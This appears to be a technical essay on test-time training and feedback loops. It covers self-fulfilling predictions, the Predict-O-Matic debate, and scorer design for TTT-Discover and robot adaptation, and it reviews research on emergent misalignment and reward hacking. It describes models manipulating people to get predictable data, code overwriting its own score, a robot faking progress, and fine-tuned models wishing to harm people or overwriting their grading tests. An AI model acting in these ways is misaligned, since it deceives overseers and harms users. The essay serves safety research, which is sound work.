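Real text can keep the damage from compounding when a model trains on its own output. When Luo and colleagues replaced 11 of the 105 generated batches with real text, evenly spaced, about 37% of the damage remained. With 21 replacements, 7% remained. With 33 evenly spaced replacements, 6% remained, but the same number in bursts left about 60%, because the model then trained only on its own output for long stretches.

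Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a theory of why some independent evidence can go a long way. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently. If a video's quality contributes $s$ minutes and the current prediction $f_t$ contributes $\beta f_t$, then refitting to the new data gives

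$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + \beta f_t}{1 + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a penalty on large predictions. Let $s$ be 2 and $\beta$ be 0.8, with no penalty. Starting from 2 minutes, the predictions go to 3.6 and 4.88, and eventually to 10. If $\beta$ is 1.5, they grow without limit, but a penalty of $\delta = 1$ makes them settle at 4. Hardt proves that with a large enough penalty, retraining settles on a multiple of the stable signal $s$, however strong the platform's influence. He extends the analysis to language models that train repeatedly on mixtures of real and generated data.

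The theory concerns idealized full refits, so we can't use it to determine how often a model like TTT-E2E needs fresh text. The video example shows that a stable loop can have large effects. With $\beta = 0.8$, a video that deserves two minutes of attention gets ten, exactly as the platform predicts.

### Three conditions for learned influence

Whether a model could learn to influence its environment depends on three conditions:

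1. Its outputs can reach the world and affect later data.
2. Some way of using that channel would lower the loss.
3. A process that shapes the model can detect this and reward it.

Harmful feedback needs only the first of these. A community might adopt a false belief because a model keeps repeating it, even if the false belief is no easier to predict than the true one. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce them in conversation, and then learn them again. In its mathematical model, a community with this feedback and a moderate amount of mutual trust inevitably settles on a false belief. The paper also reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after releases of new GPT versions. These drops fit the hypothesis, but they could also have occurred because the new versions attracted different users or uses.

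A learned strategy of influence needs all three conditions. The incentive experiments by Krueger and colleagues varied the third, because their outer loops rewarded an influence that ordinary updates ignored. Systems with the same inner loss can differ on any of the three:

| Case | Can outputs affect later data? | Could that lower the loss? | Does any process reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E reads a finished book | No | No | No |
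| TTT-E2E trains on its own text | Yes | Yes, by repeating itself | No |
| A platform refits its watch-time model | Yes | Yes, by making viewing habits more uniform | Not through refitting |
| A developer keeps the chatbot with the lowest loss on live users | Yes | Yes, by making users more predictable | Yes |

The search and selection processes that Hudson lists can also reward influence, so checking the third condition means examining them as well as the inner loop.

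### The Predict-O-Matic

Much of this debate goes back to Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), in which characters disagree about what a machine that only makes predictions will do. An intern argues that several predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine will have to choose among them. A mathematician argues that, unlike a reinforcement learner, the machine only adjusts its outputs to look more like past observations, so its predictions might never settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy.

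John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that the Predict-O-Matic wouldn't produce self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He wrote that current learning algorithms look for patterns in data about themselves as they do in any other data. The machine might include a box that makes good predictions in its model of the world, but it would not treat that box specially. He offered $100 for a clear account of how such a machine could go wrong.

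Evan Hubinger replied that a model with this split would have to store its prediction process twice, once to make predictions and once to describe the box. Training tends to favor simpler models, so he expected it to produce one that used the same machinery for both. Maxwell pointed out that people don't understand their brains just by having them. Even if Hubinger is right, a system that recognizes itself in its data still needs something to reward it for using that knowledge.

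Lukas Finnveden argued that if a company lets the machine predict the future and computes the loss from what happens next, training will favor models that find self-fulfilling predictions. Maxwell thought this sounded like reinforcement learning, which wasn't the design he had in mind. Finnveden answered that developers could train the machine this way while thinking they were doing supervised learning. He was most confident in his argument for methods that try random changes until something works, and he acknowledged that gradient descent treats the data as constant. Live data therefore meets the first condition but not the third.

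Vanessa Kosoy showed how a machine could reach a self-fulfilling prediction without being rewarded for influencing the outcome. Suppose that announcing A makes A happen 99% of the time, and announcing B makes B happen every time. The machine models the outcome as independent of its announcements, estimates how often B happens, and announces B that often. If it starts by announcing B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate rises slightly. If it refits fully after each round, its estimate reaches about 82% after 100 rounds and continues toward 100%.

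Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut for a stranger example. Suppose the machine has come to believe that the box on your desk makes whichever self-fulfilling predictions lead to the most paperclips. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. A low answer would make you neglect the records and invest in paper, which needs paperclips, so the machine predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling answer. It gives that answer, and your neglect of the records then makes it true. The belief would sustain itself once the machine had it, but so would many others, and the example doesn't explain why the machine would arrive at this one.

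In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell described a more ordinary route to self-fulfilling predictions. People ask the same question repeatedly, and each time the machine takes into account how they responded to its last answer. The answers may eventually stop changing because the machine has happened to reach a self-fulfilling one. Two machines with no knowledge of themselves could also reach self-fulfilling answers together if each learned of the other's forecasts.

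### Choosing an answer for what follows it

Steven Byrnes looked for the danger in how a predictor arrives at an answer. In *self supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, he calls an environment interactive if a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. For example, researchers might ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then immediately train it on articles about that material.

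Suppose the system gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4. Articles on pyrite are confusing, so it would give the text that follows "pyrite" a probability of only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the clearer articles on hematite. If the system looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, it compares $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ with $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$ and answers hematite, partly because that answer leads to text that is easier to predict.

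A commenter called interstice replied that this depends on how the system produces text. If it samples one token at a time, it writes pyrite 60% of the time regardless of what comes next. Interstice also doubted that gradient descent would teach a model to manipulate people. Byrnes had imagined a system that writes a plea for help from inside a graphics processor so that someone will feed it an easily predicted string of zeros. In training, such a plea would almost always be the wrong prediction, so the updates would make it less likely, even if the zeros that followed were easy to predict.

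Byrnes accepted that a consistent reasoner would not make the pyrite mistake. On learning that the answer "pyrite" leads to confusing articles, it should expect more confusing articles. But he thought that a system relying on rough heuristics might sometimes lower its estimate for pyrite instead, much as people reject a premise because they dislike its implications. He expected such a system to get this right more often than not, but saw no way to guarantee that.

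Errors like these would not form a strategy unless something rewarded them. Search is a better reason for concern. A system that ranks whole continuations meets the third condition while composing its answer, even if it was trained only to predict.

### What real isolation would require

One way to isolate a predictor is to ask it only about things its answers can't affect, such as missing words in old documents or the date of an eclipse. Maxwell suggests extending this to other questions by asking what would happen if everyone ignored the answers from this and any other powerful predictor. Byrnes would ask how people might find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI. The answers to these questions are hard to score because people do read them, so the developer never observes the world in which they didn't.

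Alternatively, a developer could seal each forecast until the event is over, then train on the result, so that the forecast is scored before anyone acts on it. In the earlier coin example, the model would learn to predict 0.7, but publishing that forecast would raise the chance of heads to 0.74. Sealing the forecasts removes the feedback from training, but it makes them slightly wrong once people use them.

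Byrnes also considers restoring a network to its earlier state after it produces an output and before it receives the input caused by that output. Test-time training is meant to do the opposite, by carrying traces of earlier text forward in the weights. A developer could compromise by letting the model train only on what it received before its first reply, then freezing the weights for the rest of the conversation. The model would then learn from the later conversation only through its context.

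Luo and colleagues found that skipping updates on text the model wrote itself prevents the damage when the labels are reliable. But this may not be enough, because the model can also influence text that others write. A user's next message is labeled "human" even if the model's flattery prompted it, and an error message comes from the computer even if the model's command caused it.

Luo and colleagues propose a method called Settlement, which measures the loss on a separate piece of real text with and without each update and discards the update if the loss rises. On generated text, it accepted only 22 of 936 updates for the smallest model, and almost all the damage disappeared. Because both measurements use the same real text, an update cannot pass by changing the text and must leave the model at least as good at predicting it.

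That protection depends on what the test measures. For a simulated shopping agent, Luo and colleagues tested updates by the reward the agent earned instead of the loss on real text. The agent completed 18.5% of its tasks exactly, compared with 10.5% when it kept every update and 16.0% when it kept none. Each proposed update still came from fitting the agent's own past actions, but whether it was kept now depended on the results of the agent's behavior.

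## When weight updates choose or change actions

Luo and colleagues tested a shopping agent that fitted its weights to its own past actions, and reward only determined which updates were kept. Other methods compute the update itself from results, so a model that trains while it works can also be optimizing an outcome. Some systems update their weights only to fit predictions, but those weights control a robot or an assistant, so improving the predictions also changes its behavior.

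### Training on one problem until something works

TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trains a language model on a single problem. The problem has to come with a program that can score any proposed solution, for instance by timing a piece of code. Starting from gpt-oss-120b, an open model made by OpenAI, the method repeats these steps 50 times:

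1. Choose starting points from a store of earlier solutions. The rule favors solutions that have led to good ones, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
2. Have the model write 512 new attempts, in eight groups of 64 that each share a starting point. An attempt consists of some reasoning followed by code.
3. Run the scoring program on every attempt. An attempt that fails a validity check scores zero.
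4. Add the attempts to the store, and take one gradient step that makes the highest-scoring ones more likely.

The method returns the best solution from any round. Nobody needs the trained weights after that.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which is the wrong goal here, because one record-breaking program is worth more than 512 decent ones. TTT-Discover instead maximizes

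$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]\Big]$$

where $s$ is the starting point, $a$ is an attempt and $R$ is its score. The gradient step pushes each attempt's probability up or down in proportion to

$$\frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]} - 1$$

Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Reinforcement learning that subtracts the average score would weight them −1, 0 and 1. With $\beta = 2$, the formula gives −0.95, −0.65 and 1.60, so the middle attempt also becomes less likely. As $\beta$ grows, the update depends increasingly on the best attempt alone. The method sets $\beta$ separately for each starting point, and a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behavior.

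This $\beta$ is closely related to the dial in the earlier REINFORCE example. When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta R}$ is roughly $1 + \beta R$, and when $\beta$ is zero, the push toward better results disappears.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
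| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul code on an H100 chip, in microseconds | 1,371 | – | 1,161 |
| TriMul code on an A100 chip, in microseconds | 4,531 | – | 2,198 |
| AtCoder contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (higher is better) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |

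The mathematical entries are bounds on constants, and anyone can check them by evaluating the function that the model's code constructed. TriMul is an operation used in AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, and the AtCoder entries come from past programming contests. The method costs only about $500 per run, but it missed the record on the second inequality, and on another GPU task its code was no faster than the best human entry. Its margin in biology is also smaller than it looks, since OpenEvolve, a search method that doesn't update the weights, reached 0.70 with the same model.

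In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' TriMul tests, the search needed both weight updates and the store of past solutions to do well. The full method's best code took 1,203 microseconds. When they froze the model but kept the store, the best code took 2,061 microseconds, and training for the average score hardly helped, at 1,986. With training but no store, the best code took 5,274 microseconds, about the same as sampling 25,600 attempts from the frozen model.

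### An adviser that learns

Guidance-TTT moves the learning into a separate model. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train a small adviser model that reads a summary of an earlier solution and suggests a change in plain language. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model with frozen weights, turns the suggestion into working code. The scoring program runs the code, and the reward is used to update only the adviser model.

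The adviser has 8 billion parameters (14 billion for one task) and gets 30 updates, each based on 128 attempts. With it, the system scored 91.89 on a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, compared with 89.40 for the best earlier AI system and 89.10 for the best human solution. On AtCoder contest 58 it scored 850,082,731, beating TTT-Discover. It also produced a solver for the Lasso, a common statistical problem, that ran about 1.4 times as fast as the previous best. On the packing puzzle, training an 8-billion-parameter adviser cost about 58% less than training a 120-billion-parameter model directly and achieved nearly the same score.

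Splitting the work between two models saves money, but it also makes the optimization easier to overlook. The model that writes the code has fixed weights, and the model whose weights change only gives advice, so neither looks like an optimizer of outcomes to a developer who audits it alone. The critic and the actor in Kenton and colleagues' example were similarly easy to misread when examined separately.

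### How far the scorer reaches

Both methods optimize outcomes entirely by changing weights, as in the earlier example where gradient descent tuned a weight until the action produced a wanted number. A limit on gradient steps wouldn't have excluded them. TTT-Discover takes 50 steps, fewer than the 128 that TTT-E2E takes to process a 128K-token context, though each TTT-Discover step uses roughly eight million tokens.

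A model that optimizes a bound in combinatorics does not seem very dangerous. The scoring program takes a list of numbers and returns the bound that follows from them. Making money, persuading somebody or disabling an off switch would not change that bound, so an attempt would not score higher for doing any of these things. This illustrates the LessWrong critic's point that most functions are perfectly safe to optimize.

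However, this system searches over programs, which can take actions when they run, unlike the numbers in the critic's example. For the mathematical problems, the system executes the model's code for up to ten minutes per attempt. If that code could overwrite the recorded score or gain access to more computers, doing so would increase the reward. The objective rewards rare successes so heavily that one such attempt among 25,600 could set the direction of training. So a scorer is properly sealed only if the score depends solely on the solution and the code can't access anything outside its task.

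Even a sealed scorer rewards only what it measures. The biology solution includes steps that directly optimize the benchmark's metric, and Eric Sun, an MIT professor who reviewed it, cautioned that better scores may not bring better biological insight. The organizers of the GPU competition noted that the winning code stores numbers at a lower precision, which the rules allow but which could cause instability in full workloads. Neither problem is dangerous, but both scorers are narrow, and the mistakes of a broader scorer would have broader effects.

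Suppose the score came from the world instead, say from sales to real customers. The algorithm could stay the same, but its mistakes would no longer be harmless, because a sales message has its effect as soon as a customer reads it. TTT-Discover can throw away thousands of bad attempts because each one uses only computing time. In Demski's terms, it is a selection process, which needs candidates that do nothing until one is picked.

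The objective would make this worse, because it barely distinguishes a poor result from a terrible one. If three attempts score 3, 0 and −100, then with $\beta = 2$ the update pushes against the two failures almost equally (−0.99 and −1.00). That is sensible when a failure is just code that somebody will delete, but it would be reckless when training a system whose failures affect people.

Robotics researchers already use the world as the scorer, on a small scale. In *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) update a robot's policy in the middle of a task. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements. A second model estimates from the images how much of the task is complete, and the reward is the change in that estimate:

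$$r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

If the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the reward is 0.05, and if the gripper drifts away from its target, the reward is negative. Updating every eight steps worked best. Success rates in simulation mostly rose by a few percentage points, and the method also helped a real robot arm on nine tasks, with ten trials each.

The learner is myopic because each action gets credit only for immediate progress, which worked slightly better than also counting later rewards. But its weight updates still favor actions that affect the world, since they reinforce whatever raises the progress estimate, and that estimate comes from a camera. In principle, an arm could earn reward by making the task look more finished than it is. The harm is limited mostly because the arm is bolted down, the task is to put a banana on a plate, and an episode lasts 160 steps.

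### A robot that adapts without a reward

A robot's weights can also change during a task without any score for how the task is going. An early example is *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, by Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020). Their policy network has a feature extractor, which turns camera images into a compact description, and two heads that use it. One head chooses actions, and the other uses the descriptions from before and after a movement to predict which action the robot took. Before deployment, the network trains on both rewards and this prediction task. During deployment there are no rewards, so the network takes one gradient step on the prediction loss at every time step.

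A robot with a single shared weight shows why this could help. The robot estimates distance as $w$ times a camera reading, and moves that far to reach an object. In training, $w = 1$ was correct. In new lighting the reading is half what it should be, so an object 10 units away gives a reading of 5, and the robot would stop halfway. Suppose it first moves 2 units, and the reading falls from 5 to 4. The prediction head estimates the movement from that change of 1 as $w \times 1$, but the true movement was 2. The loss, $(w-2)^2$, measures only the error in this estimate, not whether the robot reaches the object. Gradient steps on this loss take $w$ from 1 toward 2. At $w = 2$ the robot correctly estimates the remaining distance as 8 and reaches the object.

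The method improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments. It also raised a real robot arm's success rate at pushing a cube to a target over a patterned tablecloth from 64% to 88% over 25 runs.

The improvement depended on choosing a suitable exercise. In a maze game, guessing the last action made the agent worse in all four test environments, and in one of them its score fell from 166 to −508. Guessing how far an image had been rotated improved the score in all four. In both cases the update lowered a prediction loss. Whether the agent then did better at its task depended on whether the features that helped with prediction also helped the action head, which the prediction loss did not measure.

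Recent versions change less of the network. *TTT-VLA* (2026) keeps the policy frozen and takes gradient steps only on a latent prompt, a small set of learned numbers that the policy receives along with its instruction. Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026) build on this in *VANE*, where the training task is to predict a compressed description of what the camera will see a little later.

*VANE* also deals with the feedback problem from the last section. If a robot starts using an update at once, the update changes the images later used to test it. Ji and colleagues instead apply each update to a copy of the prompt while the old prompt keeps control of the arm. They adopt the copy only if it predicts the next few observations better. An update therefore can't pass the test by steering the arm toward scenes that are easy to predict.

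The check seems worthwhile, though the gains are small and come from simulation. In a version with one prompt, the robot succeeded 67.5% of the time without updates, 67.3% when it adopted every proposed update, and 69.0% when it adopted only those that passed the check. The full system succeeded 70.7% of the time without updates and 71.2% with them. On another set of tasks, three of four versions improved slightly and one got worse.

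### When predicting text changes behavior

The updates changed how well the robots did a fixed task. Training on text can also change which goals a language model seems to pursue.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be safe, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Some of the model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, though the training data contained nothing of the kind. A model trained on secure code didn't give such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but 6% on the 48 questions chosen beforehand.

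The model was trained with ordinary next-token prediction on the answers, so the loss did not depend on what would happen if somebody ran the code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training models on wrong answers in fields other than code can also cause broad misalignment. They made sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers in eight such fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set had this effect. After training on bad advice about cars, a model asked for ways to make money quickly suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Inside the models, they found a direction of activity associated with toxic characters. Shifting GPT-4o's activity along this direction produced misaligned answers, and shifting the fine-tuned models' activity the opposite way suppressed them.

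A toy calculation shows how training on bad answers about one subject could affect answers about others. Let the log-odds of a bad answer be $g + c$ for questions about cars and $g$ for everything else, where $g$ is a general tendency and $c$ is specific to cars. At first, $g = -4$ and $c = 0$, so the chance of a bad answer is about 2% everywhere. The model is then trained only on bad car advice until the log-odds for cars reach 4, a chance of about 98%. The loss depends only on the sum $g + c$, so its gradient is the same for both, and each rises by 4. Now $g$ is 0, so the model gives bad answers to half of all other questions. In real models the change spreads less evenly and usually much less far, but the loss still doesn't measure answers to questions outside the training data.

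The toy model also suggests that good answers on any subject should lower $g$ again, which seems to be true. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on 12 narrow sets of 4,100 prompts, one for each combination of three subjects and four kinds of task. Misalignment spread more readily to the same kind of task on a new subject than to a new kind of task on the same subject. Good data from almost any of the sets reversed the misalignment.

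Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 steps and was still no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. They conclude that developers can mostly avoid the problem by stopping training early.

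Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* In most of their runs, misalignment grew as the loss on the narrow data fell, and no learning-rate schedule they tried clearly reduced misalignment without fitting the data less well. Much of their data was bad advice, which tends to cause more misalignment than insecure code, so both results may be right. Early stopping looks like a useful precaution, but it probably doesn't work for every kind of data.

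### Learning from a description

A model can also pick up behavior from text that only describes it. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, using two sets of documents they generated about Anthropic's model Claude. In one, Claude always exploits flaws in its reward, and in the other it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no examples of it. The researchers continued the pre-training of several models on 149.9 million tokens of the first set or 92.3 million of the second, with three passes through the text.

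In the largest model from the main series, reward hacking on a set of test tasks rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents that say Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents that say it doesn't. A model from the Haiku family changed in the same way, but one mid-sized model did not cheat more after training on the documents that say Claude cheats. The most blatant behavior stayed rare. After light further training, the Haiku model tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model that was never trained on the documents.

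More realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst effects but left weaker versions of some others. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), reports a similar pattern in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pre-training data cut misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened the effect without eliminating it.

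These predictions are self-fulfilling. The model learns to predict documents that describe Claude as cheating, and when it later has to act as Claude, it cheats more, even though training never rewarded it for making the documents come true.

### How close these runs are to test-time training

The fine-tuning runs take surprisingly few steps but cover more text than TTT-E2E does. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 examples in 43 steps, while TTT-E2E takes 128 steps over a 128K-token context. If an example averages 200 tokens, 5,400 of them come to about a million tokens, eight times that context. The Anthropic models had changed by the first check, after 16 steps, but those steps covered about 14 million tokens, more than a hundred times that context.

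The training data differ more in content than in size. Every example in a set of bad advice pushes the weights the same way, whereas a novel or a code repository pushes them in many directions. The fine-tuned models were also mostly assistants that already behaved well, while Tandon and colleagues tested TTT-E2E on plain text predictors of at most 3 billion parameters and reset the weights after each text. So these experiments don't show that reading one ordinary document would make a model misaligned. The risk is more plausible for a large assistant that keeps its updates, or that trains on a long document designed to push the weights the same way on every page. *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails* reports that test-time training can weaken the protection provided by a model's safety training.

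Kenton and colleagues' test separates an update that selects for an outcome from one that only has side effects. If the scoring program rewarded slow code, TTT-Discover would learn to write slow code, so its updates select for an outcome. If the flaws in the insecure code somehow protected the people who ran it, the fine-tuning run would not change, because it would still use the same 6,000 answers. The fine-tuning therefore doesn't select for an outcome, but it can still produce a model that gives different advice, and perhaps one that would pursue different ends if it were put in charge of something. This last effect is uncertain because most tests of the fine-tuned models grade single answers rather than what a model does over a long task.

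A system can have both problems. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for bad advice. A sealed scorer therefore limits which results an update selects for, but not how the updated weights behave on other tasks. TTT-Discover avoids most of this risk because its users want the solution and can throw the weights away. A company that put the weights into an assistant would need to test the assistant again.

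That test would have to measure behavior. *VANE* checks whether an update improves prediction, and an update on insecure code would pass that kind of check on other examples of insecure code, because the updated model predicts them better.
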